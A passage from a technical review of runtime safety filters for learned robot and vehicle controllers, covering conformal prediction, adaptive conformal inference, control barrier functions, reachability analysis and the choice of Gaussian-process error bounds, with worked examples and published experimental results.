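Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any one set can fall below the target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on nuScenes, a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. The test predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead, assuming constant speed and heading, then drew a circle around that point to contain the true position 90 per cent of the time. Across 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 trajectories each, the circles reached 90 per cent coverage with only 55 per cent of the sets. A stricter variant reached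 it with every set by enlarging the average radius from 24.0 to 26.8 metres.

### Coverage when conditions change

The same paper measured how coverage changes when calibration and test data differ. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, because the predictor was a simple physics formula whose errors depend on how vehicles move, not on the city. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on vehicles that turned reduced coverage from the intended 90 per cent to 67 per cent. Since the predictor was not learned, these results show more about how conformal prediction behaves under distribution shift than about how a learned component does.

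Vehicles turn often, but even a circle calibrated on all traffic together is too small for them when they do. Its radius is 24 metres, and turning vehicles would need 29.7 metres for 90 per cent coverage. Vehicles driving straight need only 20.2 metres, so the circle is larger than necessary for them.

The paper's learned component was an image network calibrated on 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures. Its coverage was 87 per cent under the mildest added noise and 50 per cent under the strongest, against a target of 90 per cent.

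Engineers can allow for shift by adding a margin, η (eta), to q. This restores the guarantee if no error in the new conditions exceeds its counterpart in the old ones by more than η. With η set to 8 metres, coverage for turning vehicles rose to 92 per cent and the radius to 31 metres. But engineers have to know η before the car meets the new conditions. In the image tests, every method with a fixed margin lost coverage as the distortion grew.

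### What an alarm threshold guarantees

Many safety monitors use conformal prediction to set off an alarm instead of to give a range. Engineers collect scores on familiar inputs or successful runs and set the threshold q by the same formula. The monitor triggers the fallback when a new score exceeds q. By the ranking argument, at most a fraction α of familiar inputs will cause a false alarm.

A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not measure the share of dangerous inputs that a monitor will catch. Suppose a monitor ignores the camera, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each image, and raises an alarm when the number exceeds 0.95. It raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar images, as guaranteed, but also catches only 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A monitor with a useful score would catch far more under the same guarantee. Only tests on unfamiliar inputs or cases where the system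 failed can distinguish the two monitors, and these tests cover only the kinds of failure that engineers thought to include.

This matters for robots because engineers generally calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions, but the robots' control policies remain sensitive to changes after deployment (*SAFECAST*, 2026). Seo and colleagues also set their filter's threshold before deployment, using conformal prediction.

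Even the false-alarm guarantee can be hard to use with little data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested detectors on 399 attempts, 254 of them failures, by a real robot arm at eight tabletop tasks. Splitting the data left only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration, so the smallest possible α was about 0.07, and no detector could be set to a false-alarm rate below about 8 per cent.

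### When the filter changes its own data

Exchangeability can also fail because of dependence over time, even if the weather stays the same. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the conformal guarantee does not automatically hold under such dependence. A thousand similar frames from one drive contain much less information than a thousand from different drives. Engineers can reduce this problem by taking one sample from each drive or by treating a whole drive as a single data point.

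A harder problem is that the filter can change the conditions it was calibrated for. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter using distance errors recorded while a car follows lorries at 40 metres. The filter then makes the car drop back to 70 metres, where the distance network has larger errors, so q is now too small. If the engineers recalibrate using new recordings made with the filter switched on, they get a larger q, which makes the car drop back further and changes the errors again. Repeating this may bring q to a stable value after a few rounds, but the ranking argument does not guarantee this. The filter may also reduce the errors, for example if slowing the car gives sharper images, and the old q is then larger than necessary.

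Interventions are also hard to evaluate, because if the car brakes and does not crash, the recording does not show whether it would have crashed without braking.

*When World Models Lie* acknowledges this problem in its own guarantee, which assumes that trajectories in use are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The paper notes that safety filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration set contains no recovery actions. Its experiments suggest that the effect is real. In closed-loop simulation, the filter by Seo and colleagues often ended up in states it classed as unfamiliar, and the robot stalled. The robot did not stall in the hardware test, where it replayed recorded movements, so interventions could not change what came next. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

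Adding recovery manoeuvres to the calibration data should help, though it requires collecting them with a filter close to the final one.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the exchangeability assumption by letting the system correct itself while it runs. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed α with a working value α_t, which it updates after every step:

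α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and λ is a step size the designer chooses. The system builds its next range from the (1 − α_t) quantile of past scores. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the range, and a hit does the opposite.

The robot-arm experiments in *When World Models Lie* used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 at 15 steps a second. With these values, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so α_t stays level if one step in five is a miss.

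The proof of the guarantee is short. If α_t falls to zero or below, the range becomes infinitely wide, a miss is impossible, and α_t has to rise. If it reaches one or more, the range is empty, a miss is certain, and α_t has to fall. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = λ(αT − number of misses)

Since the left side is bounded, so is the right. If α_t starts at α, dividing by λT gives

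|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

This argument holds regardless of what causes the errors, so it applies in fog, to dependent frames, and to errors caused by the filter itself.

With the robot arm's settings, the right side is 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T. After 10 seconds, or 150 steps, the average miss rate may still differ from 0.2 by up to 0.11. This limit takes 57 seconds to fall to 0.02, and many robot tasks are over by then.

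This bound covers both too many misses and too few, but only too many is dangerous. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate limit for each direction. The miss rate can exceed α by at most (α + λ)/(Tλ), which is 5/T for the robot arm. This allows at most 35 misses in 150 steps, 5 more than the target rate implies.

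A smaller λ makes the range steadier, but the guarantee takes longer to tighten. With λ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the two-sided bound for the robot arm would take nearly nine minutes to reach 0.02. They tested ACI by predicting the daily volatility of share prices and measuring coverage over two-year windows. ACI kept close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed α failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Coverage averaged over two years may be adequate for an investor, but not for a car, which can crash within seconds.

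### Misses at the wrong moment

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the ACI guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The filter by Huriot and colleagues uses ACI, so it has the same limit, and its misses can all occur close together.

Suppose a car uses the robot arm's settings and enters a patch of fog when α_t is 0.2. Its predicted range can miss the true value five times in a row before α_t reaches zero and the range becomes unlimited. The car then plans as if it can see nothing, and brakes. Those five steps take a third of a second, and at 23.4 m/s the car travels about 8 metres in that time.

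A long stretch of easy driving beforehand makes this worse. On a clear road, errors are smaller than most of the earlier ones, so nearly every step is a hit and α_t keeps rising. Eighty hits in a row, which take just over five seconds, would raise it from 0.2 to 1. The car would then enter the fog with its narrowest range, which could miss 25 times in a row, for 1.7 seconds and 39 metres. Those 25 misses would be less than 3 per cent of the steps in a minute of driving, well below the 20 per cent target.

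A smaller α helps. At 0.01, each hit raises α_t by only 0.0005, so the same climb would take more than two minutes of consecutive hits. However, the range must then be wide enough to contain nearly every past error, which makes the car drive more slowly.

A filter can also concentrate the misses in the steps when the learned controller is driving. When the range is unlimited, the fallback is in control and a miss is impossible. If this happens half the time, an overall miss rate of 20 per cent can mean a miss rate of 40 per cent in the remaining steps.

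Designers often cannot use an unlimited range. *When World Models Lie* caps its range because very large ones include situations that make no physical sense. With a cap, misses can continue for as long as the errors stay above it. The paper proves a modified guarantee that combines ACI with calibration on whole trajectories. With its hardware settings, this guarantees a miss rate of at most 0.45 plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

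ACI also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. A robot that predicts its next camera image gets that feedback a fraction of a second later, but a car that estimates how far away it could detect an obstacle may drive for an hour on an empty road without getting any.

### A test on simulated race cars

Lin and colleagues tested whether these methods warn of collisions in two simulations of cars steered by learned controllers. In one, a small F1Tenth race car used 21 laser distance readings to steer through a square corridor 1.5 metres wide. In the other, a car drove on a two-lane track among other vehicles.

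The monitor takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five. It then computes a safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus a required minimum of 0.3 metres in the corridor or 5.4 metres on the track. ACI sets an allowance for error based on how much past predictions overestimated this margin. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance. It can check each prediction only after five steps, so its corrections are always late.

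Lin and colleagues then changed the conditions by removing three or five of the laser readings, adding noise to them, or putting up to five other vehicles on the track instead of one. They set α to 0.1, so coverage should have been 90 per cent. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage was 92 per cent in the familiar corridor but 72 per cent with the strongest noise. On the track, it was 83 per cent in familiar conditions and 64 per cent with five other vehicles.

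They also tested a robust version with an extra allowance for limited shift, but its coverage was even lower, between 36 and 52 per cent. They point out that the shift exceeded the method's limit in every setting, which explains why the guarantee failed. However, the extra allowance should have raised coverage above the ordinary method's, so the comparison needs some caution.

ACI kept its coverage within the theoretical bounds in all these conditions, but the bounds are loose. The longest corridor runs lasted 200 steps, and with λ = 0.005 the guarantee allows a miss rate of about 20 per cent over such a run, twice the target.

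The next table shows the alarms' recall before each slash and their precision after it. Recall is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The last column shows the results with retraining, in which the system saves the cases it predicted badly, trains additional predictors on them, and later selects the predictor that best fits the current situation.

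| Setting | Ordinary conformal | ACI | ACI with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, familiar | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.56 | not used |
| Corridor, five readings missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Corridor, strongest noise | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Track, one other vehicle | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 0.75 | not used |
| Track, five other vehicles | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

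In most settings, ACI caught at least as many dangers as ordinary conformal prediction, but it often raised more false alarms. With five other vehicles, nearly half of its alarms were false. The results in the familiar corridor also varied a lot between the ten trials.

The row with five missing readings is the most informative. Ordinary conformal prediction had 88 per cent coverage there, almost on target, and ACI was within its bounds. Yet both monitors failed to predict 44 per cent of the dangerous situations, probably because the coverage failures were clustered. In an example with three readings missing, Lin and colleagues show that the predictor did badly at the corners. The straight sections make up most of the corridor, so good predictions there can keep average coverage high while the monitor fails where the car is most likely to hit a wall.

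Retraining raised recall in that setting to 94 per cent, because it improved the predictions instead of only widening the allowance. The average warning also lengthened from 3.1 steps to 4.8, out of a possible five. But retraining requires examples from the new conditions, so the first car to lose five laser readings would have only a monitor with 56 per cent recall.

The simulations gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A real car would have to estimate these positions with the same kind of perception network whose errors are in question. The monitor also only raised alarms and never took control, so the experiment does not test how its accuracy would change once its interventions altered where the car drives.

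## Turning uncertainty into limits when a physical model exists

The stopping formula turns an estimate of visibility into a speed limit, but it covers only one simple case. More general methods work for machines whose motion engineers can describe with equations except for an unknown part, such as the effect of a gust of wind, a slipping wheel or a payload of uncertain weight. These methods use the uncertainty signal to bound the unknown part, then permit only actions that are safe for every value within the bound.

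### Barrier functions with a margin

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the machine's state that is positive in safe states. For a robot near a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The safety filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ (gamma) is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the wall, h may fall quickly. Close to the wall it may fall only slowly, and at the wall it may not fall at all. A robot that always uses its full allowance loses the same fraction of the remaining distance every second, so it never arrives.

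The filter has to predict the rate of change from a model, and the prediction has some error. If σ is the standard deviation of that error, the filter can subtract a margin of β (beta) standard deviations:

predicted rate of change of h − βσ ≥ −γh

As long as the real error stays below βσ, the original condition also holds.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and drives towards it at speed u. A disturbance, such as wheel slip, averages zero but can push the robot towards the wall. The predicted rate of change is −u, so the highest permitted speed is γh − βσ. With γ = 1 per second and β = 2, a σ of 0.2 m/s permits 1.6 m/s, and a σ of 0.8 permits only 0.4. If σ rises to 1.2, the limit becomes −0.4 m/s, and the robot has to back away at that speed or faster. (With a second wall close behind it, it might have no permitted speed at all.)

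The limit is zero at a distance of βσ/γ, which is 0.4 metres for the smallest of these σ values and 2.4 metres for the largest. The margin is therefore a stand-off distance that grows with uncertainty.

Many robots take forces as commands instead of speeds, and a force changes the distance to the wall only after a delay. High-order CBFs deal with this by also limiting how fast the approach speed may change. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines such a function with a neural network that learns, during operation, what the physical model leaves out. The network learns outside the control loop so that it does not slow the robot's reactions. In two simulated cases, the filter became less conservative as it collected data, and safety held in every run, exceeding the guaranteed probability.

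Only some model errors affect the barrier function h. An error in the robot's predicted motion parallel to the wall, for example, does not change its predicted distance from the wall. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures only the part of each error that affects h, and sets the margin with split conformal prediction. This gives a smaller margin than bounding the whole error would.

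Sometimes h depends on something learned. In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) studied a mass on a spring, using a Gaussian process to learn the energy function from a few noisy observations. This made both the edge of the safe set and the predicted motion uncertain. They gave each its own allowed failure probability, so the overall failure probability is at most the sum of the two. For example, allowing 3 per cent for the edge and 2 per cent for the motion gives an overall guarantee of at least 95 per cent.

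### When the robot misjudges its own position

So far the robot has known its distance from the wall exactly. If a learned perception network estimates it, the filter evaluates h in the wrong place. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this. They write the rate of change of h as F(x) + G(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. If the estimate x̂ is off by at most ε (epsilon), the filter requires

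F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_γ + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂)

L_F, L_G and L_γ are the Lipschitz constants of F, G and γh, meaning the most that each can change per unit of change in the state. Multiplying each constant by ε gives the largest error that a wrong position can cause in that term.

For the wall robot, F is always 0 and G is always −1, so L_F and L_G are zero and L_γ equals γ. The speed limit becomes γ(ĥ − ε), where ĥ is the estimated distance. If the robot estimates 2 metres and may be wrong by up to half a metre, it can drive at up to 1.5 m/s, as if the wall were half a metre closer. In machines whose response to a command depends on their state, L_G is not zero and the margin grows with the size of the command, so the filter favours smaller commands when perception is poor.

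Dean and colleagues also use this condition to work out where engineers should collect more training images. They calculate how large a perception error is tolerable at each state, then assume that the error shrinks as the number of training images from nearby states grows. They acknowledge that this error model is simplified. They rely on it because the filter needs an error bound at every state, while machine learning research usually studies average error.

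The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. With an ordinary CBF, the Segway left the safe set. From the same starting state, it stayed inside when the margin was added with the error bound ε set to 0.2. The largest estimation error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above that bound, so the formal guarantee did not strictly cover the run. The Lipschitz constants were also only estimated from a grid of sample points. The test shows that the margin helps, but not all of the proof's assumptions held, even in simulation.

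*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) deals with small drones that have poor satellite positioning. It lists this method among current approaches to bounded perception error. It also discusses filtering the observations before they reach the learned controller, instead of filtering only the controller's actions.

### Planning inside an error tube

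A CBF filter checks only the next instant. Predictive control plans a sequence of commands over the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again, so a robot can slow down well before a narrow doorway. However, errors can build up over the length of the plan.

Suppose the robot plans in steps of 0.1 seconds and a disturbance can push it at up to βσ = 0.4 m/s. It can drift up to 0.04 metres from the plan in each step, or 0.8 metres in 20 steps. A robot that had to stay 0.8 metres from every obstacle could not get through the doorway.

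However, the robot can correct its course on the way. If a simple feedback controller removes a fifth of the deviation at every step, the largest possible deviation is

0.04 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.04 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 metres

The robot therefore stays inside a tube with a radius of 0.2 metres around the planned path. The planner tightens its constraints to match, keeping the path at least 0.2 metres from the wall and reserving some speed for corrections. Correcting a fifth of a 0.2-metre error in a tenth of a second takes 0.4 m/s, so a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s can plan to use only 1.6 m/s. If σ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s, the radius grows to 0.8 metres and the usable speed falls to 0.4 m/s.

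The tube does not have to depend on what the robot learns. In an earlier design by Aswani and colleagues, the controller learned a better model to improve performance but used a fixed model to enforce its constraints. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) object in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a fixed model at best limits exploration and at worst fails to keep the real machine safe.

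Newer designs set the allowance from measured errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal error bounds for a model learned from camera images. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains the plan with a learned barrier function and derives a safety condition that depends on the error of an ensemble of models. Its probability bounds apply to the physical system only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one.

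### Reachability against the worst disturbance

Reachability analysis computes in advance every state from which the machine can avoid failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the standard method as a game. One player chooses the controls to avoid the failure states, and the other chooses the disturbance, such as wind, to force the machine into them. The second player can respond to each control as the first player chooses it. Real wind does not respond to the controls, but one of the possible winds will still be the worst for them.

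The result is a value function V(x), the smallest distance from failure that the machine will reach if it starts at x and both players act optimally. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. V also defines a safe controller, which always picks the command that raises V the most under the worst disturbance.

Suppose a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is falling towards the floor at 2 m/s. Full thrust slows it at 5 m/s², but unknown forces can raise or lower that rate by up to 1.5 m/s². In the worst case it slows at only 3.5 m/s² and needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres to stop. If the bound on the unknown forces shrinks to 0.5 m/s², it needs 0.44 metres, but if the bound grows to 4 m/s², it needs 2 metres. A tighter bound therefore lets the quadrotor fly lower, provided the bound is correct.

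For more complicated machines, a computer has to solve for V on a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large problems into smaller ones.

### The quadrotor and the fan

Fisac and colleagues learned the disturbance bound from flight data. The quadrotor measures its acceleration and subtracts the acceleration predicted by the physical model. A Gaussian process fitted to these differences gives a mean and a standard deviation σ(x) for the unknown force at every state x. The bound at x is the interval within 1.96σ(x) of the mean, which should contain the true value with 95 per cent probability. A reachability program then uses these bounds to compute V.

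The resulting filter is "least-restrictive", meaning it switches to the safe controller only when V reaches zero and returns to the learning controller once the quadrotor is back inside the safe set.

This protects the quadrotor only if the bound is correct, and recomputing the bound and V can take minutes. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a faster check. Between updates, the quadrotor uses each new measurement to recalculate the probability that the true force lies inside the current bound. If the probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is well above zero.

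For example, suppose the old estimate at some height was zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a 95 per cent bound of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 m/s², the probability that the old bound is correct falls to 64 per cent.

The safe controller comes from the same doubtful model, but a theorem justifies relying on it in smaller regions inside the safe set. Each region consists of all states where V is at least some positive number. The controller can keep the quadrotor inside such a region as long as the bound is correct along the region's edge, even if the bound is wrong outside. The check therefore shrinks the safe region towards states where the model still agrees with the measurements.

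A full check would calculate the probability that such a region exists. This requires joint probabilities over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The team therefore checked only the current state in its flights. This gives the much weaker guarantee that, with at least the threshold probability, V will not fall at that moment.

They tested the system in three flight experiments that required the quadrotor to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. The first used a fixed bound and no online check. The learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor immediately went into free fall, and the safe controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The two controllers then alternated rapidly for a while, which slowed learning, but after about a minute the quadrotor was roughly following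 its target path.

In the second experiment, a learned bound produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor began with a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² and replaced it after 10 seconds with one learned from the first few measurements. The measured forces soon came close to the edge of the new bound, and the check repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A later update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a smaller safe set, and the quadrotor could follow its path again without these interventions.

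In the third experiment, the team used a lighter quadrotor with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s² and turned on a floor fan after about 45 seconds. The fan blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the floor several times, even though the safe controller was active. With the check, it detected the mismatch, climbed, and avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

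This is good evidence that an online check can rescue a filter whose bound has become wrong, but the conditions were favourable. The model had only two variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's state. The airflow also strengthened gradually towards the floor, so the quadrotor could detect the mismatch before it reached the strongest flow, whereas a sudden downdraught would give less warning.

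Fisac and colleagues also suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process when conditions change slowly, so that old measurements count for less. This would help with the worn brakes that a standard Gaussian process misses.

### Bounds from an ensemble

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks trained to predict the machine's motion. Their bound extends three standard deviations on either side of the networks' average prediction. They treat uncertainty about the machine's own drift separately from uncertainty about the effect of its commands. Uncertainty about the effect of a command grows with the command's size, so the safe controller can reduce it by giving smaller commands.

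In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 0.6π radians (108 degrees) of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed safe set lay entirely inside the true one. Using only the networks' average prediction produced a set that included unsafe states. Split conformal prediction with 95 per cent coverage produced an empty safe set, because it gives one bound for all states and large errors in a few states made that bound too wide everywhere.

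The next experiment used a small wheeled robot carrying a payload inside a rectangular area. The controller based on the average prediction let the robot leave the area from two starting points that the controller had classed as safe. The controller with the ensemble bound had a smaller safe set, and it kept the robot inside from two nearby points in that set. A filter based on a textbook car model also let the robot leave.

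These results come from only a few runs, and the guarantee requires the true errors to lie inside the bound at every state. Wang and colleagues call ensemble disagreement a heuristic measure and accept that it may not match the true errors. For instance, a mistake shared by all five networks would not widen the bound.

### What happens when the bound is too small

All these guarantees depend on the same condition, and a small violation can break them. In the wall robot example, σ is 0.2 m/s and the margin is 0.4 m/s. If the disturbance is really a sloping floor that moves the robot steadily towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, and the robot always uses its full allowance, it settles 0.1 metres from the wall. If the drift is 0.5 m/s, the robot reaches the wall after about three seconds, although it is backing away at 0.4 m/s by then.

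The size of the margin depends on β, which practitioners often guess. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined this habit in SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms for tuning controllers on real machines. SafeOpt tries a new setting only if a Gaussian process predicts acceptable performance even after subtracting βσ. As far as the researchers know, every implementation replaced the theoretically justified β with a heuristic, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Some of these implementations worked well on real robots, but the safety proof does not hold for a guessed β.

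A proven value does exist. For a failure probability of δ (delta), it is

β = B + (R/s) √(2 ln(det(I + K/s²)/δ))

Here K, I and s² mean the same as in the Gaussian process variance formula, and R limits the size of the real noise. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies compared with what one would expect from the kernel. With this β, the whole function stays within the bound at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary 95 per cent interval applies to only one point at a time, so a function can lie inside it at most points but outside it at a few.

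Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function violated the bound at one or more points for an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the number must have varied greatly between functions. The data came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the bound, which makes violations more likely, but a filter most needs its bound where it has little data.

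They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function and counted the runs that tried an unsafe setting.

| How the researchers set β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

With δ set to 0.01, about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. The formula for β adds the norm B directly, so a norm of 10 makes β larger than 10, more than five times the common guess.

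The last row is a harder problem because its formula is safe only if B is correct, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine. The many known expressions for the norm require the function itself or give only lower limits. Choosing a very large B does not solve this, because the bound can become so wide that the algorithm never tries anything new.

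SafeOpt chooses settings for a controller, whereas a safety filter checks individual actions, so these failure rates do not carry over directly. A safety filter can still use the same form of bound, a multiple of the standard deviation. Fisac and colleagues used 1.96 standard deviations at each state, and Wang and colleagues used three.

### Replacing the guess

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. Suppose a controller setting scores 10 in a test, noise can change the score by at most 1, and any score above 5 is safe. If the true score changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the setting, every setting within (10 − 1 − 5)/2 = 2 units is certain to be safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO, tries only settings that this rule allows and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them, so a wrong β can slow the search but not make it unsafe.

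The Lipschitz constant is still an assumption, but engineers can read it as a limit on how sensitive the machine is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and warn that practitioners must judge each case separately. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but deliberately overestimates it from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

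By contrast, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that Lipschitz constants are hard to certify from limited data, and that using a single constant for all states makes the safe set too small. Similarly, the filter in *Neural Barriers* becomes overly conservative when the unknown remainder has a large Lipschitz constant.

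Their own method computes β from the Gaussian process. It draws 1,000 possible versions of the machine's dynamics from the model and finds the largest error of each in standard deviations. For a failure probability of 10 per cent, it uses the 901st smallest of these values as β. This is the ranking argument from split conformal prediction, applied to simulated functions instead of recorded data. This β covers only the grid points that the reachability program uses. A second formula covers all states but gives a larger β.

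The first test of the method used a system with two state variables drawn from the Gaussian process itself, so the model's assumptions were correct. For a 10 per cent failure probability, β was 4.73 with the ranking method and 6.45 with the stricter formula. At the worst grid point, the true dynamics were 4.41 standard deviations from the prediction, so setting β to 2, 3 or 4 would have given a wrong bound there. For the wall robot with σ at 0.2 m/s, raising β from 2 to 4.73 would cut the permitted speed from 1.6 to 1.05 m/s.

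The ranking method recovered 74.6 per cent of the true safe set, compared with 51.3 per cent for a method based on a Lipschitz constant. On a second system, which did not come from the model, the ranking method recovered 92.4 per cent and the Lipschitz method 11.4 per cent, even though the Lipschitz method used a constant computed from the true dynamics. With a different kernel, however, the ranking method's share fell to 57.0 per cent. None of the computed sets contained an unsafe state.

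These are strong results for the size of the safe set, but the data had no noise, and the guarantee is a probability over all the systems that are plausible under the Gaussian process. If the kernel is a poor fit for a particular machine, the stated 90 per cent may not apply to it. In contrast, LoSBO's guarantee is certain for any machine that satisfies the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit. An engineer who can justify such limits from physics has good reason to use them and accept a smaller envelope. Without that justification, the engineer has to defend a kernel instead. Neither approach would have covered the fan, which changed the forces on the quadrotor after the team had set its bound.

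## What stays guaranteed when the envelope itself moves

A bound that follows changing conditions could cope with the fan, but it moves the edge of the envelope while the machine is in motion. Many safety proofs assume a fixed edge, so they need extra conditions when it moves.

A machine can lose three properties when the edge of its envelope moves. Safety means that the machine never leaves the safe set. Stability means that after a disturbance, the machine converges on its target or at least stays close to it. Recursive feasibility means that if a permitted action exists now, one will exist at every later step.

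A machine can have one of these guarantees without the others. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that follows its path stably but swings from side to side and hits an obstacle. A car parked on the shoulder may be safe but will never reach its destination. A filter without recursive feasibility can work for an hour and then reach a state in which it rejects every command, even full braking. The machine may still avoid a crash, but the filter no longer guarantees it.

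### How fast an envelope may shrink

The stopping formula shows when this happens. A car at speed v needs a distance of D = vτ + v²/(2a) to stop, and it is inside its envelope as long as D is no larger than its sensing range d. When the car brakes at a, its speed falls by a every second, so D falls at a rate of

(τ + v/a) × a = v + aτ

The braking car therefore stays inside its envelope only if d shrinks no faster than v + aτ. With a = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, d can shrink at most at 25.4 m/s when the car is travelling at 23.4 m/s, and at most at 18 m/s when it is travelling at 16 m/s. The range must take at least 1.8 seconds to fall from 80 to 40 metres.

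If the range halves suddenly, the car has no permitted action. It would have to slow to 16 m/s or less within one control cycle of 0.1 seconds, but full braking reduces its speed by only 0.4 m/s in that time.

Some common causes of poor visibility satisfy the condition. The car approaches a hilltop or the edge of a stationary fog bank at exactly v, which leaves a margin of 2 m/s. Fog that drifts towards the car at 3 m/s breaks the condition, and so does a camera failure.

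The calculation also assumes that the brakes are already slowing the car. During the delay τ, D stays the same while d shrinks, so the car needs a reserve distance. If the range may shrink at 20 metres per second, the reserve is 10 metres. A car that can see 80 metres then has to plan for 70 and drive at 21.7 m/s instead of 23.4.

The wall robot can also end up with no speed that satisfies its limit. Its speed limit towards the wall is γh − βσ, with γ = 1 per second and β = 2. Half a metre from the wall, the limit is 0.1 m/s when σ is 0.2 m/s. If σ jumps to 0.8 m/s, the limit becomes −1.1 m/s, so the robot would have to back away at 1.1 m/s or more, but its top speed is 1 m/s.

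Uncertainty signals can jump from one camera frame to the next, even when real conditions change slowly. A designer could smooth the signal so the envelope never shrinks too quickly. The filter would then always find a permitted action, but if the real range had halved, the car would still be driving too fast for it.

### Bounds that only tighten

The problem disappears if new information can only reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the wall robot drifts towards the wall at an unknown constant speed between 0 and 0.6 m/s, and each measurement of the drift is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s. A measurement of 0.3 narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.4. A second measurement of 0.35 allows 0.25 to 0.45, so the new range is the overlap, 0.25 to 0.4.

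Adaptive controllers that work this way use set-membership estimation. Since the robot always keeps the overlap, its worst case never gets worse, and a plan that was safe for the old range is also safe for the new one. Fisac and colleagues prove a similar result for safe sets, showing that an invariant set remains invariant if the new bound on the disturbance lies within the old one everywhere along the set's edge.

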